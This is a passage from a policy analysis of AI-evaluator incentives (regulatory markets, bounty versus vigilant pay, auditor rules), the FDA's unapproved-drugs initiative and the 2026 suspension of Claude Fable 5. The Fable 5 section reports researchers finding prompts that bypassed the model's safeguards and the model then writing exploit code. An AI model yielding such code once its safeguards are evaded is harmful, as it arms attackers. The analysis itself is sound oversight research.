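Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators develop ways to achieve it and apply for licences. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

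In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the goal and nobody can opt out, whereas the certifiers in Ball's would write their own standards and developers could decline to join. In principle, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, because one that competed on leniency would lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark also hope that the business would attract investment in new test methods, and that private regulators would expose rivals they caught cheating.

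Their example for frontier AI is the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. The government announces a date by which developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts grants licences to companies whose work justifies "high confidence" that attackers can't get help making such a weapon from the model. At first the experts rely on their own judgment and review the companies often. They add more specific requirements as they learn.

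A government can count car accidents but not the biological attacks that a good evaluation prevented, and years might pass without an attack even if an evaluator is careless. The experts would therefore have to judge the evaluators' methods, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to find outside government. Weil objects that a government able to police evaluators this well would have less reason to outsource the work.

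Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own technical staff and a secure budget. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an underfunded federal overseer, and the credit-rating agencies, which had no formal oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. But they argue that overseeing five or ten private regulators is easier than overseeing 1,000 companies. That may be true of banks or employers that use AI, but there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might have as many evaluators to watch as developers, and each evaluator might have only one or two clients. Hadfield and Clark also warn that two or three developers would be too few to sustain competition between private regulators.

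### Paying for catches or for vigilance

The government could also pay evaluators itself. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of doing so, using a version of the racing game that Han and colleagues applied to voluntary promises. In this version, an evaluator oversees the developers and can either invest in good methods, which catch 60% of unsafe developers, or be careless and catch none. A careless evaluator breaks even on its fees, while a good one loses 1 unit.

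The government can't tell good evaluators from careless ones, but developers can. Developers choose to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the evaluator is good.

Under a bounty, the government pays an evaluator for catching unsafe developers. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays every evaluator but takes the money back from one that misses unsafe conduct it should have found. With the paper's payment of 1.2 units, an evaluator's profit is:

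| Developers' strategy | Bounty: good evaluator | Bounty: careless evaluator | Vigilant: good evaluator | Vigilant: careless evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the evaluator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When developers are always unsafe, a good evaluator has a 60% chance of earning the bounty. That makes the bounty worth 0.72 on average, less than the evaluator's loss of 1. Under vigilant pay, it keeps the money only 36% of the time (60% of 60%), presumably because it has to catch both developers in the race.

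A larger bounty doesn't solve the problem. A bounty of 2 units would make good methods profitable as long as developers stayed unsafe, since the expected bounty would be 1.2. But developers would notice the good evaluator and start behaving safely. With no unsafe developers to catch, the evaluator would lose 1 unit and become careless again, and the developers would return to racing. A bounty pays only for catching unsafe developers, although the main benefit of a good evaluator is deterring them.

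A good evaluator deters unsafe development by giving developers a higher payoff for being safe. Suppose unsafe development carries a 60% risk of disaster and the rival is racing. Under a careless evaluator, a developer earns about 30 per round by racing too and loses 1 by being safe. A good evaluator slows any unsafe developer it catches to half the safe speed, so the developer earns 39 by being safe and about 25 by racing.

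Vigilant pay works when developers respond to the evaluator's quality, as in the table's last row. A good evaluator keeps its payment because its developers are safe, and a careless one loses it. Good methods are then worthwhile if the payment is larger than their extra cost, which is 1 unit here. But if developers become safe whatever the evaluator does, a careless evaluator earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so evaluators stop investing in good methods and unsafe conduct can return. In the paper's calculations, many evaluators, but not all, invest under vigilant pay when the risk is in the range where racing hurts both developers, while none invest under bounties.

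The result depends on the government finding out what careless evaluators missed, and the model assumes it always does. If the government discovered only one miss in ten, a careless evaluator would keep 90% of its payments, and the payment would have to be more than ten times the extra cost of good methods. The government might discover a missed biological danger only after an attack. It could retest a sample of approved AI models, but it would need testers at least as good as the evaluators it was checking.

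*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the journal version of the paper, reports that vigilant pay has a weaker effect with about ten AI companies than with fifty. Frontier AI has fewer than ten companies. Adding a bounty makes vigilant pay less effective and might also tempt evaluators to exaggerate or invent unsafe conduct. It may be hard to attract evaluators with vigilant pay, since few firms want a business that one missed defect could ruin.

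In the model, a government regulator that detected unsafe conduct equally well would deter more of it than private evaluators do. Bova and colleagues still favour private evaluators, because a government regulator would also slow developers down when the risk is low and racing is worthwhile. Private evaluators stop investing when they can't deter unsafe conduct, which limits this slowdown. But the basic model, like the earlier game, leaves out harm to outsiders. When Bova and colleagues add large harm of this kind, slowing developers too much becomes a minor concern, so private evaluators have less of an advantage for the dangers that most need testing.

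### Secret tests and paid evaluators in a simulation

Dave and colleagues study similar questions with a computer simulation that runs for 40 monthly rounds. Language models play six AI developers, a regulator and four kinds of funder, making decisions such as how much a developer spends on research and safety. Fixed rules govern the evaluator, the media and 51 customer groups. For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which fixed rules made every decision.

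The main experiment replaced public benchmarks with private ones. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between the score a developer published and how well its model served the customers whose needs most resembled the benchmark. Private benchmarks should narrow the gap if they make scores harder to game. The gap shrank on ten of the thirteen benchmarks but grew on the other three, and did so on those three in all ten runs with the main language model.

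One of the three was a clinical reasoning benchmark. Knowledge made up 65% of the score in its public version, but developers' models were better at reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it more. The private version gave more weight to reasoning, so scores rose even though the models had become no more useful to clinicians.

When the private benchmarks used the same weights as the public ones, the gap on each benchmark grew in some runs and shrank in others, without a consistent pattern. The change in weights therefore produced the main result, and most of that result is simple arithmetic. In the version with fixed rules, rescoring the same models with the private weights reproduced at least 93% of it. Dave and colleagues use the change in weights to represent several effects, including memorisation of public questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about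 whether a real evaluator could stop developers from training to the test by keeping its questions secret. It does suggest checking that a private test still measures the same danger as the public one.

In a smaller experiment, the evaluator was a business, and developers could pay it for up to ten attempts per round and for early information about how a new benchmark would be scored. In two runs with language models, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction grew slightly, and the average share of their budgets that developers spent on safety fell by about one percentage point. Market concentration also fell in both runs, whereas it tended to rise in the thirty runs with fixed rules. Two runs are too few to establish any of these effects. The evaluator in this experiment never grades leniently, but its scores can still be misleading because it sells extra attempts and advance information.

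The simulation measures customer satisfaction, not harm to outsiders, and leaves out developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities. Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses and say it "predicts no real market."

### Evaluators who answer to whoever pays for mistakes

Supporters of private evaluation often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the insurers needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned down. Weil draws a different lesson from this history than those supporters do, which is that UL earned its authority while it answered to the insurers.

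Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, which looks like the rating agencies' conflict of interest. Weil argues that the arrangement still works because the people who buy an electrical product are usually the ones it might hurt, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. Frontier AI mostly lacks this check because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model.

He would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer do the evaluation or hire someone to do it. In the earlier insurance example, an insurer covers $9 billion of liability, and skipping the test adds $180 million to its expected claims. If the insurer accepts an empty test but charges the premium for a real one, it expects to lose that $180 million, whereas an auditor that accepts an empty test keeps its fee and probably its client.

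Weil's other example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is closer to frontier AI because it protects people who didn't buy the product. Car insurers fund the institute, which rates, among other things, how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay the claims.

UL's later history also shows that a tester can stay honest when the companies it tests pay for the work, provided somebody else can punish it for mistakes. For AI, that could be a regulator or a court. Insurers aren't a complete answer either because, as Weil acknowledges, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in a catastrophe that would cost more than it could pay. For those dangers, he would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and add public oversight. The government would therefore still need its own experts for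 the worst risks.

### Rules for hiring and paying auditors

Current laws and bills mostly leave the developer as the auditor's customer and try to limit what it can do as one. Illinois's SB 315 relies on annual outside audits of large developers, so a developer can't skip a year when it expects bad results. But repeating the audit every year doesn't make a lenient auditor stricter.

California's AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. It also requires each audit report to list deficiencies, which makes it harder for an auditor to claim falsely after an accident that it had warned the developer. But a registry improves quality only if the state checks the auditors' work or removes bad auditors. Connecticut may approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot, according to Weil. The state could examine so few closely, but it may hesitate to drop one if that leaves companies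 with few alternatives.

Anthropic's draft bill would forbid developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the result. In 2025, evaluators proposed minimum conditions for independent work that also cover such payments. A ban prevents a bonus for passing, but an auditor can still lose future business over a harsh report. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report leads the developer to switch auditors, the auditor loses $10 million in expected profit, even though its fee never depended on the result.

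Brundage and colleagues address this problem more directly by recommending standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors. They also want a body that can audit the auditors and revoke their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accounting firms of American public companies. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

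In one such arrangement, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would use it to hire the evaluator for each model. An evaluator could then be strict without losing a developer's business. But the body would need a way to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and in such a small field it might not have many to choose from.

### What a reward could be tied to

A government that rewards evaluation also has to define how thorough the evaluation must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole company as well as its models.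 AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the developer.

A reward for reaching AAL-1 would partly pay leading developers for scrutiny they already accept. AAL-2 would be a better condition because auditors who can see internal records are more likely to find test results the developer left out. Under the paper's recommendations, auditors could also choose their own measures instead of checking those the company chose, which makes it harder to train a model to the test. A higher level wouldn't prevent a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, so the rules on hiring and paying auditors would still matter.

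The government could pay the reward for completing an AAL-2 audit, whatever the auditors found. The developer would then have less to gain from a favourable report, although customers and regulators might still react to a bad one. But an AAL-2 audit can't rule out deception, so the penalty for hiding results would also need to be well above the value of the reward.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that they can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its model, and recommend that they lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. A six-month sales advantage could easily outlast the findings it was based on, unless the developer had to repeat the audit after each major change to keep the advantage.

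## What happened when exclusivity was offered for testing old drugs

Drug regulation has also rewarded companies for testing products that people already use. From 2006, the FDA gave companies a chance to become the only seller of an old medicine if they were the first to get it approved. Americans had been taking some of these medicines for generations.

### Why the drugs had no approval

A 1938 law required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and a 1962 law required them to show that the drugs also worked. Both laws exempted some older drugs, provided their makers didn't change them. Nasr, Lauterio and Davis (2011), in *Unapproved Drugs in the United States and the Food and Drug Administration*, explain how thousands of other products stayed on sale. Some manufacturers decided for themselves that experts generally recognised their drugs as safe. The FDA also let companies sell copies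 of old drugs without separate approval. After the 1962 law, it had outside scientists review about 3,400 drugs it had approved only for safety, but the review left out many drugs that had never been approved. The FDA later identified about 5,000 unapproved products. It believes that few, if any, qualify for the exemptions, because a drug loses its exemption if its strength, formulation or labelling changes.

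A product can be unsafe even when doctors have long used one of its ingredients. Doctors had injected premature babies with vitamin E since at least 1949. In 1983 a company sold a stronger, unapproved version called E-Ferol, which also contained a high concentration of other chemicals. E-Ferol killed 38 babies and seriously injured 43, according to the Federal Register's *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (2021), a notice from the FDA and the health department.

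### A reward that depended on enforcement

Under the Unapproved Drugs Initiative, the FDA told manufacturers to apply for approval or stop selling, and it planned to act first against the drugs that posed the greatest risks. To encourage early applications, it said it might give later applicants less time before acting against their products. Pink Sheet's *Drug Price Hikes Shortages Follow FDA Crackdown On Unapproved Drugs* reports that the first company to win approval would then have "a period of de facto market exclusivity".

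Suppose ten companies sell the same unapproved tablet and one of them wins approval. If the FDA does nothing, the other nine can keep selling theirs cheaply, and the first company gains little from the money it spent on approval. If the FDA gives the nine a year to win approval or stop selling, and approval takes them two years, the first company has the market to itself for a year. If the FDA gives them two years, the first company gets no exclusivity.

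A company that ran a new trial could also earn the ordinary three years of exclusivity. But that exclusivity only blocks the approval of copies, and the makers of unapproved tablets had never asked for approval. They could ignore it unless somebody forced them off the market.

By 2021 the FDA had taken 45 actions against unapproved drugs, some covering several products: 13 public notices, 15 warning letters and 17 informal requests. Companies withdrew hundreds of products in response. Since 2011, the agency has also said it may act at any time against unapproved drugs that reached the market after September 19 of that year.

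### Colchicine

Doctors have treated gout with extracts of the autumn crocus, the source of colchicine, since the eighteenth century. No company had FDA approval to sell colchicine as a single-ingredient drug until 2009, when URL Pharma, where Nasr and his co-authors worked, won approval for its brand, Colcrys, after running a trial. The trial followed 185 participants for 24 hours, according to *The Unapproved-Drugs Initiative Is Coming to an End* (Melehani, 2021).

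An earlier randomised trial, published in 1987, had already compared colchicine with a placebo. Guglielmo (2013), in *The Colchicine Debacle*, sets the two side by side:

| Trial and treatment | Pain at least halved after 24 hours | Stomach or bowel side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1987, colchicine | 41% of joints | 100% of patients |
| 1987, placebo | 9% of joints | 25% of patients |
| URL Pharma, high dose | 32.7% of patients | 76.9% of patients |
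| URL Pharma, low dose | 37.8% of patients | 25.7% of patients |
| URL Pharma, placebo | 15.5% of patients | 20.3% of patients |

The newer trial confirmed the 1987 trial's finding that colchicine works. More usefully, it showed that a low dose relieved pain as well as a high one, with far fewer side effects. For every 100 patients who switched from the high dose to the low one, about 51 fewer would have side effects. The European League Against Rheumatism had already recommended low doses in 2006, but doctors now had a direct comparison. URL Pharma also studied how colchicine interacts with other medicines, and the Colcrys label gives lower doses for patients taking certain drugs that can raise colchicine to dangerous levels.

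The company received three years of exclusivity for gout and seven for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease that doctors had treated with colchicine for decades. It then sued to remove competing tablets from the market, relying on other laws because only the government can enforce the approval requirement directly. In 2010 the FDA ordered manufacturers to stop making and shipping unapproved tablets that contained only colchicine.

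Melehani reports that the price rose from $0.09 to $5 a tablet. Someone taking one tablet a day would have paid about $33 a year before the increase and $1,825 after it. *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, a 2017 review, reports a similar rise in the pharmacy price, from less than $1 to almost $200 for 30 tablets.

Competition took longer to return than the three years of exclusivity for gout. Takeda, which had bought URL Pharma, sued Hikma Pharmaceuticals for patent infringement over a rival colchicine product and lost. Hikma's product reached patients in 2015, more than five years after the FDA approved Colcrys.

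Guglielmo cites Kesselheim and Solomon, who concluded that the approval brought no meaningful improvement in public health. That seems too harsh, because the dosing result could spare many patients a day of vomiting or diarrhoea, and better advice on interactions can prevent poisoning. But patients didn't need Colcrys to get these benefits, since a doctor who read the trial results could have prescribed a low dose of the nine-cent tablets. Removing those tablets gave patients more assurance about manufacturing quality and labelling, but it contributed to the trial mainly by paying for it.

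The payment was probably far too large. Suppose URL Pharma spent $50 million on its studies and application. At an extra $4.91 a tablet, patients and insurers would have covered that by buying about 10 million tablets, a year's supply for 28,000 people taking one a day. The company would have needed to sell more than that because pharmacies and wholesalers take some of the price, but millions of Americans have gout. A public grant could have paid for the same trial without raising the price.

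### Prices and shortages across the programme

To find out whether colchicine was an exception, Ravi Gupta and colleagues at Yale studied 34 classes of drugs that the FDA had targeted between 2006 and 2015. They compared the two years before the FDA acted or a company voluntarily won approval with the two years after. Mezher (2017) reports their results in *Study Finds FDA Action on Unapproved Drugs Led to Higher Prices*.

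Across the 26 classes with available price data, the lowest average wholesale price in each class rose by a median of 37%, and the middle half of the increases ran from 23% to 204%. For ten products that had been sold without approval and later won it, prices rose by a median of 122% from just before approval to just after.

Shortages became more common too. Half of the 34 classes had one in the two years before, and almost three-quarters had one in the two years after. The median shortage lengthened from 31 days to 217. A shortage is likely when the FDA removes several manufacturers at once and the remaining one can't expand quickly or has a problem at its factory.

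At least one drug won approval in 19 of the classes, but companies ran new clinical trials for only two of them. For the others, they submitted reviews of published research or bioequivalence studies, which test whether a product delivers the same amount of drug into the blood as another version. URL Pharma's trial was therefore unusual. Any advantage most companies gained came from documenting what doctors already believed, although the FDA also checked their factories and labels.

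The study compares each drug only with its own past, so it can't show how much of the change the FDA caused. Inflation, which the agency objects that the price estimates ignored, was only about 2% a year, or 8% over four years, so it can't explain most of a 37% increase. The lack of a comparison group matters more, because shortages were increasing across the United States around 2010 and companies sometimes raised the prices of old drugs that the initiative didn't cover. One was Daraprim, approved in 1953, whose owner raised the price sharply in 2015 when no generic version was on sale. Gupta's thesis, *Generic Drug Policy In The U.S*, found that 77 of 210 drugs eligible for generic competition had three or fewer approved generics, so many owners were in a position to do the same.

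Wholesale list prices may also differ from what hospitals and insurers paid. Still, Healio's *FDA's Unapproved Drug Initiative decreased market competition* (2021) reports that a later study led by a Harvard medical student also found higher prices and less competition. The initiative probably caused some of the price increase, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

Companies that buy drugs for hospitals give much higher figures. Vizient looked at four drugs, including vasopressin and neostigmine, whose prices had each risen by more than 500% since approval. According to PharmaNewsIntelligence, it estimated that the added cost of 23 drugs could reach $29 billion. Of that, $8.75 billion over five years was projected for 19 drugs by assuming that their prices would rise as the first four had. Those four look like a poor guide, since their increases were more than four times the median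 for Gupta's ten products. Premier, another purchasing company, says in its *Statement on CMS Reversal of the Withdrawal of Guidance* that the price of potassium chloride rose from $40.86 in 2015 to $236.93 in 2016 and that the initiative left a single supplier. Both companies want lower prices for their customers, so their figures are better read as the buyers' case than as independent measurements.

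### What the FDA says the initiative achieved

The FDA defends the initiative mainly by pointing to the products it removed. Between 1969 and 2006, the agency received 665 reports of harm associated with unapproved quinine sulfate, including 93 deaths. It also learned of 21 deaths between 1983 and 2006 among children under two who had taken medicines containing carbinoxamine. Manufacturers had promoted these medicines for young children although nobody had studied their safety in that group. Such reports are a good reason to warn doctors or stop sales, even though they don't prove that the drug caused each death.

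Competition also returned for both drugs. By February 2021, patients could buy five approved versions of quinine sulfate capsules, four of them generic, and six approved carbinoxamine products, five of them generic. Gupta and colleagues followed prices for only two years after each action, so they could have missed a later drop in prices.

These benefits came mostly from enforcement and better labels. The FDA could have acted on the deaths without promising exclusivity, although having an approved quinine product made it easier to remove the unapproved ones, because patients who needed the drug could still get it.

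### After the 2020 termination notice

In November 2020, the health department, which includes the FDA, announced that it was ending the initiative. The department said the FDA's enforcement guide was "linked to prescription drug price increases and shortages", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *HHS Shuts Down FDA's Unapproved Drugs Initiative*. It withdrew the guide and suggested that some old drugs might not need approval.

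In May 2021, under the next administration, the department and the FDA withdrew the termination notice, calling it "legally and factually inaccurate". They also said they had found no evidence that the department had consulted the FDA, or even told it, before publishing the notice. The withdrawal didn't restore the old guide, but the FDA promised a new one and said it would meanwhile keep acting first against the drugs that posed the most risk. Unapproved drugs had needed approval throughout, because the guide only described how the agency would use its existing powers.

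The FDA was still dealing with unapproved old drugs in August 2026, when it told makers of thyroid medicine from dried pig glands that it would publish guidance on enforcement and on how to seek approval. About 1.5 million Americans were prescribed these products in 2024, according to *FDA Signals Enforcement Shift on Unapproved Desiccated Thyroid Extract Products* (2026) in Pharma Now, which is partly AI-written. The agency is concerned that hormone levels vary between batches. It has signalled that it will tolerate companies working towards approval, but may act against any whose poor quality control puts patients at risk.

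### Why the results differed

Exclusivity is easier to justify when nobody knows the answer to an important safety question. For colchicine, the useful questions were about dose and interactions, not whether the drug worked. But the FDA rewarded companies for getting approval, regardless of how much they added to what doctors knew. It could have listed the missing evidence for each drug and rewarded only companies that supplied it, much as it specifies the trials it wants in children.

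As with paediatric exclusivity, the size of the reward had little to do with the cost of the work. A 24-hour trial in 185 people earned the same three years of exclusivity as a much longer and larger trial, and those years were worth more if the company could raise its price further. Gupta and colleagues proposed making approval conditional on guarantees about price and supply, but Melehani doubts that the FDA has the authority to enforce them. Joseph Ross, the senior author of the Gupta study, wanted the agency to fix the initiative rather than end it.

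The effect on patients depended on what else they could take. Carbinoxamine is one of many antihistamines, so few people needed the unapproved versions. But people with familial Mediterranean fever rely on colchicine, and they had to pay the new price or find someone else to pay it. The FDA could have protected them by leaving the old tablets on sale until several companies had approval, but URL Pharma would then have had much less reason to pay for the trial.

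## AI models released before their testing is finished

Outside evaluators often get only a few days to test an AI model before its release, so the model can reach millions of users before important tests are finished. A regulator that wants the missing tests must then deal with a product people already rely on, as the FDA did with colchicine.

In the running example, testing before release costs $220 million, of which $200 million comes from delay. Once the model is on sale and earning $50 million a week, the same test costs only $20 million because the developer loses no sales. Suppose the model stays on sale for a year and a defect is equally likely to cause its disaster in any week. If the test takes the first four weeks, it comes too late to prevent 4/52 of the expected harm, so the developer's expected benefit falls from $40 million to about $37 million. That still exceeds the $20 million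 cost, so testing now looks profitable without any reward.

But a bad result costs the developer more after release. Before release, it could have fixed the defect in private. Now it may have to suspend a model that customers have built into their own products, and some of them will leave for good. Anyone the model has already harmed can use the test report in court. If these losses come to $1 billion, a 2% chance of finding the defect raises the expected cost of the test from $20 million to $40 million. That is slightly more than the benefit, so the developer leaves the model untested.

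A reward or penalty of a little over $3 million would now be enough to change the developer's mind, compared with $180 million before release.

Testing after release can even be better for the public than delaying the release. If the developer tests during the first four weeks of sales, $34 million of preventable harm remains (4/52 of $440 million). Waiting four weeks would cost society $80 million, after allowing for the sales that go to rivals. On these figures, the developer should release first, provided it runs the test immediately and can fix what it finds. Waiting is better if more than 18% of the preventable harm would fall in the first four weeks. That could easily happen with a model that is good at hacking, because attackers would hurry to use it before defenders had repaired their systems.

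### Five ways to treat a model already on sale

A legislature that makes testing compulsory must decide how to treat existing models. The table applies five treatments to the running example, again assuming that a model stays on sale for a year.

| Treatment | What the developer has reason to do | Preventable harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Release before the cut-off date and never run the test | $440 million |
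| Two-year grace period | The same, since it will retire the model before the test is due | $440 million |
| Provisional release, with the test due in four weeks | Release, then test | $34 million |
| Suspension until the test is complete | Test before release, if it expects the regulator to enforce the rule | None |
| Reward for testing after release | Release, then test to collect the reward | $34 million or more |

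Exempting models released before a testing law takes effect encourages developers to hurry. A law that requires every new model to undergo the test leaves the developer in the example $60 million worse off. If its model is nearly ready when the law takes effect, the developer can avoid that loss by releasing a week early, and it would pay up to $60 million to do so. The easiest way to save a week may be to cut short the tests it would have run anyway, so the law could temporarily reduce testing. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting only models that were already on sale when they announced the rule.

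Whether provisional release works depends on what happens to a developer that doesn't finish testing. Drug companies have often left promised studies unfinished once a drug was on sale. The developer in the example would certainly finish if its permission to sell lapsed automatically, but a regulator may not be willing to shut down a product with millions of users because a report is late. A fine that rises each week is easier to impose, and it wouldn't have to be large.

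Paying for late tests does no harm in the running example, because that developer was never going to test before release, but it can lead a more careful developer to delay testing. A company that could test before release with only two days' delay would lose about $14 million in sales but still end up about $6 million better off, so it would test. If the government then offered $15 million for testing models already on sale, testing late would leave the company $12 million better off, so it would release first. The government could avoid this by paying at least as much for early tests, or by limiting the offer to models already on sale when it announces the reward. Limiting the offer fails if developers expect the government to repeat it.

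### Conditions from old drugs

A government that pays for testing AI models after their release should specify the evidence it lacks, such as results from a simulated biological attack using a particular model, and pay roughly what the work costs. The FDA did neither for old drugs. The government should start with the models that could do the most harm.

Long use without a disaster is some evidence that a model is safe, but how strong it is depends on the type of danger. If a defect in the example is certain to cause a disaster within a year, then after six months without one, the chance that the model has the defect falls from 5% to about 2.6%. This reasoning applies to faults that ordinary use would reveal, but if nobody has yet tried to make a pathogen with the model's help, its record is little evidence of whether it could help them.

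As with old drugs, the harm from a suspension depends on what else people can use. Most users of a suspended AI model can go back to its predecessor or switch to a rival the same day. Businesses may need longer because they have to check that their software still works with a different model.

### Europe's extra two years

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The current text of *Article 111*, the Act's transition rule, gives developers until August 2, 2027 to make models released before then comply. Two years is long for a frontier model, since the leading one typically keeps first place for about seven weeks. Developers will have replaced most of the models the rule covers by the deadline, so in practice it is close to a permanent exemption.

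The EU rule gave developers a reason to release models before August 2025, but probably a weak one, because the European Commission couldn't fine developers for breaching these duties until August 2026, even for new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days too late to qualify for the extra time to comply.

A similar rule with immediate fines would be easier to exploit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside another product. The FAQ also says that not every modification creates a new model. A developer could therefore launch a modest model just before a deadline and improve it in small steps afterwards. How much it could improve the model this way would depend on which changes the Commission treated as creating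 a new model.

Two other parts of the same article show how much the length of a transition matters. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, the Act generally covers older high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, only if their design changes significantly. This resembles the American exemption for old drugs whose makers didn't change them, and gives companies the same reason to leave an outdated product alone. By contrast, companies whose systems generated synthetic images, sound or text before August 2, 2026 got only four months to start marking the output as artificial. Few products will disappear in that time, so the duty will apply to most of the products it was meant for.

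### When the evaluator misses its deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI didn't finish within a period set by law, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

A deadline protects the public as well as the developer, because in the running example a delay of more than about 21 weeks costs society more than the test is worth, even after allowing for the sales that go to rivals. But under the proposal, permission to release the model is automatic once the deadline passes. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review of the proposal written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest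 when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension instead.

CAISI might often be overloaded. Khan estimates the funding implied by an early draft of the House bill at about $100 million a year. If five developers each released four models a year, that would be $5 million per evaluation, a quarter of the direct cost of the test in the running example. Khan expects a shortage of experts to be a bigger problem than a shortage of computing power, because CAISI would compete with the industry for staff.

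Developers could also add to the delay. A developer that expected an embarrassing report would benefit if CAISI ran out of time and had no findings to publish. The developer could answer questions slowly or provide a version of the model that is hard to test. The law could discourage this by starting the testing period only when CAISI has everything it needs.

Khan's extension would make the developer pay for the agency's lateness. Each extra week would cost the developer in the example $20 million if its rivals had to wait too, and $50 million if they didn't. It would be cheaper to let the model go on sale while CAISI finishes testing, and to keep the duty to publish the findings and respond to them. An extra week on sale without the test allows about $8.5 million of preventable harm, whereas an extra week of waiting costs society $20 million. An extension would make more sense if CAISI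 had already seen signs of a serious danger, or if the developer planned to publish the model's weights.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and switched it off for every customer three days later on the US government's orders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours in the weeks before launch trying to get around the model's safeguards.

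Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past those safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said that the method made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

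That comparison comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but the government has given few details in response. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to tell which danger the order was meant to prevent.

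#### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one without first publishing a rule. This letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

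Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Using a model also may not count as exporting it. Export law covers the release of technology to a foreigner, but a Fable 5 customer sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that a foreign company might ask an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers.

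Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes the order as the first use of export controls on access to an AI model. He considers it at least plausible, unlike the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. But he notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

No court has settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes legal drafting software, asked a federal judge on June 23 to cancel the order. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), an item from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Other developers therefore can't be sure whether the government could do the same to them.

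#### Customers and the terms of return

Legion said in its complaint that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", although the model had been on sale for only three days (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). *Total Recall*, by the market research firm Forrester, says that few large companies had yet built the model into their products and that the suspension probably did large companies little harm. Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded their subscriptions between June 9 and 14 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026, citing Forbes). The same order six months later would have caused much more disruption, which is a good reason for a regulator to finish its checks soon after a release if it can't finish them before.

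The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers got the model back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconveniences customers.

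Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well. It would:

- give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, along with their safeguards;
- tell them quickly about significant ways around those safeguards;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
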